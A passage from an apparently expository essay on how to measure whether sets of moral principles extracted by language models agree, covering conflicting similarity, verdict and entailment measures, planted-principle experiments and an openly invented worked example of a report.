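Some cases don't have a natural edit. Only 12 of Sauter and Schirmer's 67 dilemmas about breaking promises yielded a usable version that spelled out the benefits, compared with 45 of 55 dilemmas about killing. Their rules kept the main outcomes of each story fixed. An editor allowed to invent a new harm would presumably succeed more often, but might add the same one, such as an injured neighbour, to every story.

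*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) describes sensible safeguards. The editor may declare an edit infeasible, and a separate model judges every rewrite. If a rewrite fails, a stronger model gets one chance to correct it, and the researchers discard it if it fails again. But discarding cases can bias the comparison. If it is hard to write a believable story in which a trivial promise conflicts with serious harm, the remaining cases will mostly involve weighty promises, and the results won't show any difference between the sets over trivial ones.

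The editing model also affects the result, since one model might usually satisfy A by adding an emergency and another by removing the promise. Skalnes and colleagues had each model edit its own answers, so changing the model changed both the answers and the editing. Their results therefore can't show which of these changes made Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.20 exceptions. For moral cases, it would be better to give the same starting cases to at least two editors and compare the transfer for each kind of edit.

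The model that edits a case should not also judge whether the edited case satisfies a set of principles. van Nuenen and Sachdeva kept their editing model out of the judging because a model may respond to the style of its own writing. With principle sets, a model that reads "serious harm" broadly may also edit Dana's case so that staying at home spares somebody embarrassment, then accept the edit as satisfying A. A second model with a narrower reading would reject it.

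## What it means when the measures conflict, and how to test them

Applying all three measures to the same pair of principle sets often gives mixed results. To interpret them, an evaluator first needs a cutoff for each measure. Reasonable cutoffs for agreement are a textual similarity well above that of unrelated sets, a rate of disagreement no higher than the rate between a set and its own paraphrase, and entailment in both directions. Six mixed results are then possible, and they fall into four kinds of conflict.

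### Different wording, same verdicts and content

A and B in the promise example share almost no words, but they give the same verdicts and entail each other. The obvious explanation is that one paraphrases the other, and low textual similarity is little evidence against that.

However, the verdicts and the entailment judgment may share a mistake if they come from the same model. A model that treats "grave" as meaning "serious" will apply A and B alike and judge them equivalent. A second model or a few people should apply both sets to cases that might count as serious but not grave, such as breaking a promise to spare somebody a week's illness. If the verdicts still match, the two sets very probably differ only in phrasing.

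### Similar wording, different verdicts

A small change in the text can reverse a verdict, and the pattern of disagreements usually shows what kind of change it was. If an exception changed, the sets disagree only on cases with the relevant feature, as A and D do on cases 6 and 8, where breaking the promise prevents serious harm. If a "not" was lost, they disagree on nearly every case the principle covers. If a priority changed, they disagree only on cases where two principles conflict.

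An evaluator can find the pattern by listing the features of each case on which the sets disagree. To confirm it, they can undo the suspected change and run the probes again. For instance, replacing "even if" with "unless" in D should remove its disagreements with A. If disagreement remains and follows no pattern, the interpreter may be inconsistent.

### Same verdicts, but one set does not follow from the other

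Either the probes left out the cases where the two sets give different verdicts, or the interpreter's verdicts did not depend on the text of the principles. Testing the interpreter under each set on a proposed counterexample to the entailment would show which.

If the interpreter reaches different verdicts on the counterexample under the two sets, the probes missed a difference between them. If the verdicts are the same, running the case again with the relevant principle reversed shows whether the interpreter follows the text. If it does, the entailment judgment is more likely to be wrong, and the person who offered the counterexample may have assumed something that neither set states.

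### Same content, different verdicts

If two sets of principles entail each other, anyone who consistently follows one also follows the other. So if two sets judged to entail each other lead to different verdicts, either something outside the text caused the difference or the entailment judgment was wrong.

The first step is to rule out noise by comparing the disagreement with the repeat baseline. If the disagreement is well above the baseline, the interpreter may be using an unstated rule for conflicts between principles, such as a majority vote, which gives more weight to an idea that one list splits into two principles. This can be tested by stating a priority rule in the prompt and rerunning the probes. If the disagreement then falls to the baseline, the unstated rule was the cause. Clifford and colleagues suggest flagging such unstable cases so that people can revise the principles.

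| Wording | Verdicts | Mutual entailment | Likely cause | Check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| different | same | yes | paraphrase | have another interpreter judge borderline cases |
| similar | different | no | changed exception, negation or priority | sort the disagreements by feature, then undo the change |
| either | same | no | untested cases, or an interpreter that ignores the text | run the counterexample, then reverse the principle |
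| either | different | yes | noise, or an unstated rule for conflicts | compare with the repeat baseline, then state a rule |

The table covers all six mixed results, since the third and fourth rows each stand for two.

### What genuine disagreement requires

Knowing where two sets of principles differ doesn't settle whether they genuinely disagree. On one view, they disagree only if they give different verdicts on some possible case, because moral principles are for deciding what to do. If two people would agree on every possible case, they would always act and advise alike, and it is hard to see what their dispute would be about.

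This view counts possible cases, even unlikely ones. A and C disagree even in a town where people always release each other from promises when serious harm is at stake, because we can easily imagine someone refusing to do so.

On the other view, a difference in the reasons also counts. Suppose two runs both return A, but each adds an explanation:

- "Breaking a promise is wrong unless it prevents serious harm, because it betrays somebody's trust."
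- "Breaking a promise is wrong unless it prevents serious harm, because everyone benefits when people can rely on promises."

If the explanations don't limit the rule, the two versions give the same verdict on every case. But they explain differently why breaking a promise is wrong, and someone who had been let down might care a lot about which explanation was right. Whole moral theories can also agree on verdicts but differ in their explanations. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that the best versions of Kantian ethics, contractualism and rule consequentialism support the same principles.

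Defenders of this second view can add that reasons guide people when circumstances change. If nobody in a society relied on promises, someone who accepted the explanation about general benefit might drop the rule, while someone who accepted the one about trust might keep it. But they would then reach different verdicts on a possible case, which the first view also counts as a difference. The two views give different answers only when the reasons differ but the verdicts would match in every possible case, however far-fetched.

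The first view is easier to apply to sets extracted from bare verdicts. These verdicts contain no reasons, so two different "because" clauses may just be two guesses by the extractor. The second view is more useful when people have written down their reasons, as annotators sometimes did in the study by Bell and colleagues. It also matters more if the principles are meant to explain a community's morality to its members rather than to decide cases.

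The choice affects how to test entailment. If entailment concerns only verdicts, the two versions above are equivalent. But a judge who reads the full sentences will probably say that neither follows from the other, because one gives trust as the reason and the other gives general benefit. So it is best to remove the "because" clauses before testing entailment and to compare the reasons separately.

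### Existing tests with planted principles

To test how well a measure works, we need principle sets whose relation we already know. Researchers can get them by planting principles, which means choosing the principles first and then generating verdicts that follow them.

Findeis and colleagues did this to test Inverse Constitutional AI. They made three datasets, each with three principles and ten pairs of texts per principle. The first used principles that neither people nor models should generally favour or oppose: cats over dogs, green over blue, and lemon over raspberry ice cream. The second favoured truthful, helpful and polite answers, and the third reversed those preferences. The extracted principles helped a model reproduce the preferences in the neutral and reversed datasets, and often closely matched the planted principles. But they judged the match by reading the lists, so the experiment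 didn't test a measure of similarity.

Henneking and Beger came closer. They planted five principles from the original Constitutional AI work by having GPT-4o rewrite answers to follow one principle at a time. A language model then matched the principles in each extracted set with the planted ones and scored the similarity of the matched principles from 1 to 10. They also scored the planted set against itself and against an unrelated set adapted from the cats-and-dogs principles.

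| Set compared with the planted principles | Similarity (1–10) | Preferences reproduced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The planted set itself | 5.8 | not reported |
| Extracted, original method | 5.0 | 92% |
| Extracted, first improved method | 5.0 | 94% |
| Extracted, second improved method | 5.4 | 93% |
| Unrelated principles | 2.2 | 62.5% |

A set compared with itself should score 10, so a score of 5.8 is a strong reason to doubt the judge. Henneking and Beger suspect that the judge matched and rated principles poorly, and that differences in format may have contributed. They recommend comparing the other scores with 5.8. If we rescale the scores so that the unrelated principles get 0 and the planted set gets 1, the extracted sets score between 0.78 and 0.89.

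The measure clearly separates related sets from unrelated ones. But the experiment included no near-misses, such as a planted principle with its exception changed, so it doesn't show whether the measure would detect a contradiction. The two columns rank the improved methods differently, but neither difference means much with only 50 test pairs and five principles.

### When the extractor guesses

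Low similarity between an extracted set and a planted one could mean that the extraction failed, the measure failed, or both. *HypoBench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows how much extraction depends on task difficulty. The researchers planted rules such as "Students with an A in Math will be admitted" in synthetic data and asked language models to recover them. They scored each model by multiplying the share of relevant features it found by how accurately it described their effects.

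On the simplest datasets, the best model scored 93.8%. When the rules combined more features, the best score fell to 38.8%. Noisy outcomes and irrelevant features also lowered scores, to around 40% for the model that did best on the simplest data.

The models also guessed some planted rules without seeing any data. Given only a description of the task, they all scored above 50% on the simplest versions of the college admission and shoe sales tasks, but below 20% on tasks about elections and personality. Good grades are an obvious reason to admit a student. When Liu and colleagues reversed the admission rules, so that an F led to admission, most models still recovered the simple rules from the data, but the average score fell below 15% for complex rules.

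Two extraction runs might agree on "Do not lie" because any model would suggest it, whatever the verdicts were. Running the extractor on the same cases with the verdicts removed would show how much of the agreement comes from such guesses.

If several sets of principles fit the verdicts equally well, even a perfect extractor can't tell which one was planted. *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested models on problems with several correct explanations, all of which a program could list. It scored whether a model's explanations fitted the observations, whether they were distinct, and how many of the possible explanations they covered. As the number of possible explanations grew, models could still give valid answers, but they repeated themselves more and covered a smaller share. Repeated extraction runs could therefore agree because the extractor keeps returning the same principles,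 even when others fit the verdicts equally well.

### Explanations that look right

A description can score well on a sample of cases and still be wrong, as a 2023 experiment shows. Researchers used GPT-4 to write short explanations, such as "years, specifically four-digit years", for 300,000 neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL. Each neuron produces a number, called its activation, for each piece of text. GPT-4 then predicted each neuron's activations from its explanation, and the explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

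Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, sampled 300 neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8. They tested each explanation on sentences that fitted it and sentences that activated the neuron. Only 64% of the sentences that fitted an explanation activated the neuron, and only 50% of the sentences that activated the neuron fitted the explanation. The original scores did not predict which explanations did well on this test (the correlation was −0.1).

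Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that activates only on "2000" but is explained as "year 2000 and 2001". The original score used ten texts, five random and five that strongly activated the neuron. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random texts does is about 0.5%, so the mistake will almost certainly go unnoticed. Test sentences written from the explanation would reveal it. Similarly, a principle with a clause about serious harm should be tested on cases where breaking a promise prevents serious harm.

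Huang and colleagues also changed the neurons' activations directly. If some neurons represent years, copying their activations from a sentence about 2000 into one about 2023 should make the model continue as if the year were 2000. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their explanations had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones. Neurons chosen by how closely their activations tracked the concept had a much larger effect.

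These results come from an old model and one early method, so they don't show how good newer explanations are. The lesson about testing still applies. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) is a more recent example. It planted 351 causal rules in simulated datasets about topics such as health and finance. AI systems saw only the data, while the evaluator kept the simulation and tested each proposed rule by changing the relevant variables and measuring the outcome. The best system had an F1 of 0.49, compared with 0.35 for the strongest alternative.

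In many of its failures, it found a relevant variable but wrongly described the effect or its conditions. A and C differ by the same kind of mistake, which a measure that only checks whether two principles concern the same topic would miss. The evaluator also gave credit for correct rules that nobody had planted. A test with moral principles should do the same, since an extracted principle can follow from a planted set without matching any one principle in it.

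None of the experiments described so far applied all three measures to principle sets extracted from the same moral verdicts. Skalnes and colleagues came closest. They matched criteria, correlated scores and edited answers using the same rubrics, and got conflicting results. But those rubrics were about health questions, and no one had deliberately given them a known relation to each other.

### A test of the measures

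A test for moral principles could adapt the design by Findeis and colleagues as follows:

1. Write several planted sets of three principles, with ten cases per principle. Include principles that models usually accept, ones they usually reject, and neutral ones about an invented custom, such as "Entering a house left foot first is wrong unless it is raining".
2. Describe each case by its features and have a program compute the verdict from the planted principles. A model can turn the features into a story, which people then check.
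3. Choose cases that distinguish the planted set from its near-misses. For A, these could be four ordinary broken promises, three that prevent serious harm and three to which the promisee agrees. Add a few cases in which two principles conflict, and state which takes priority.
4. Run the extractor at least six times on each collection, and a few times without the verdicts.
5. Write variants of each planted set: paraphrases, versions that split or merge principles, near-misses with one changed exception, negation, scope or priority, and unrelated sets. Compute their verdicts on every combination of features to confirm how each variant relates to the original.
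6. Apply all three measures to the pairs without revealing which kind each pair is.

Different models should write the variants, apply the principles and judge entailment. In *Searching for What Matters*, Claude Opus 4.8 both proposed candidate rules for planting and made the final decision on whether a system had recovered them, so its tendencies could have influenced both steps.

A simple way to score a measure is to ask how often it rates an equivalent pair above a non-equivalent one. Let *E* be the equivalent pairs, *N* the others and *s* the measure's score. Then

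$$\text{AUC}=\frac{1}{|E||N|}\sum_{e\in E}\sum_{n\in N}\left(\mathbf 1[s(e)>s(n)]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf 1[s(e)=s(n)]\right)$$

AUC stands for "area under the curve", after a graph that gives the same number. A perfect measure scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

The promise example has one equivalent pair, A and B, and five that are not equivalent. The Jaccard similarity of A and B is higher than that of only two of the other pairs, so Jaccard similarity has an AUC of 0.4, slightly worse than guessing. The AUC of behavioural agreement depends on which cases are used as probes. It is 1 on all eight cases, because only A and B agree on every case, but 0.5 on the five cases with observed verdicts, because all six pairs tie.

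A real test needs far more pairs. With 50 equivalent pairs and 50 near-misses, an AUC of 0.80 has a margin of error of about 0.09, and more if many pairs come from the same planted set. The evaluator should also report a separate AUC for each kind of near-miss and for unrelated sets, because an average could be high just because unrelated sets are easy to detect.

The extracted sets need a separate analysis, because nobody knows in advance how they relate to the planted ones. People can translate each extracted principle into the planted features, and a program can then compute how often each pair of sets agrees across all combinations of those features. A good measure should rank the pairs in roughly the same order as these agreement rates.

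A measure that passes this test could still fail on real verdicts, because planted principles are tidier than the ones behind most people's moral judgments, which may not follow a short list. If a measure fails to distinguish A from D in the test, it will probably do no better on real verdicts.

### A worked report

Here is what a report on one pair of runs might look like. All the numbers are invented.

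Two runs of one extractor, with different random seeds, each drew five principles from the same 300 moral verdicts. One interpreter applied both lists to 200 random probes and 60 directed ones, and "does not apply" counted as a third verdict. When it applied List 1 twice, its verdicts differed on 5% of each group of probes. Ten people judged entailment, and a principle counted as entailed if at least eight of them judged that it was.

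| | Lists 1 and 2 | List 1 and its paraphrase | List 1 and an unrelated list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best-match F1 from embeddings | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Disagreement on random probes | 6.5% | 6% | 46% |
| Disagreement on directed probes | 80% | 8% | 97% |
| Principles of the other list that follow from List 1 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Principles of List 1 that follow from the other list | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

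Each list contains one principle that doesn't follow from the other list, although the two look like paraphrases when compared by wording and by verdicts on random probes. List 1 excuses breaking a promise when doing so prevents serious harm, as A does, while List 2 excuses it when the promisee agrees, as C does. Nine of the ten people said that someone could accept either list and reject the other's promise principle, and they described cases like 6 and 7 to show it.

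The evaluator wrote the directed probes from those descriptions. In 30 of them, breaking the promise prevented serious harm without the promisee's agreement. The lists gave different verdicts on 21 of these, and in the other nine the interpreter didn't classify the harm as serious. In the remaining 30 probes, the promisee agreed but the act prevented no harm, and the lists differed on 27. Without any principles, the interpreter permitted 55 of the 60 acts, so each list made it condemn many acts it would otherwise have permitted.

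Only four of the 200 random probes had exactly one of the two excuses, and the lists differed on three of those. The other ten disagreements were about as many as noise alone would produce. In everyday use, the lists would therefore give different verdicts on about 1.5% of cases, though this estimate is very rough because it rests on only three cases.

The original verdicts don't support one exception over the other, because each of the 14 broken promises they cover had either both excuses or neither. Collecting verdicts on about twenty broken promises with only one excuse each would help show whether people accept List 1's exception, List 2's, both or neither.
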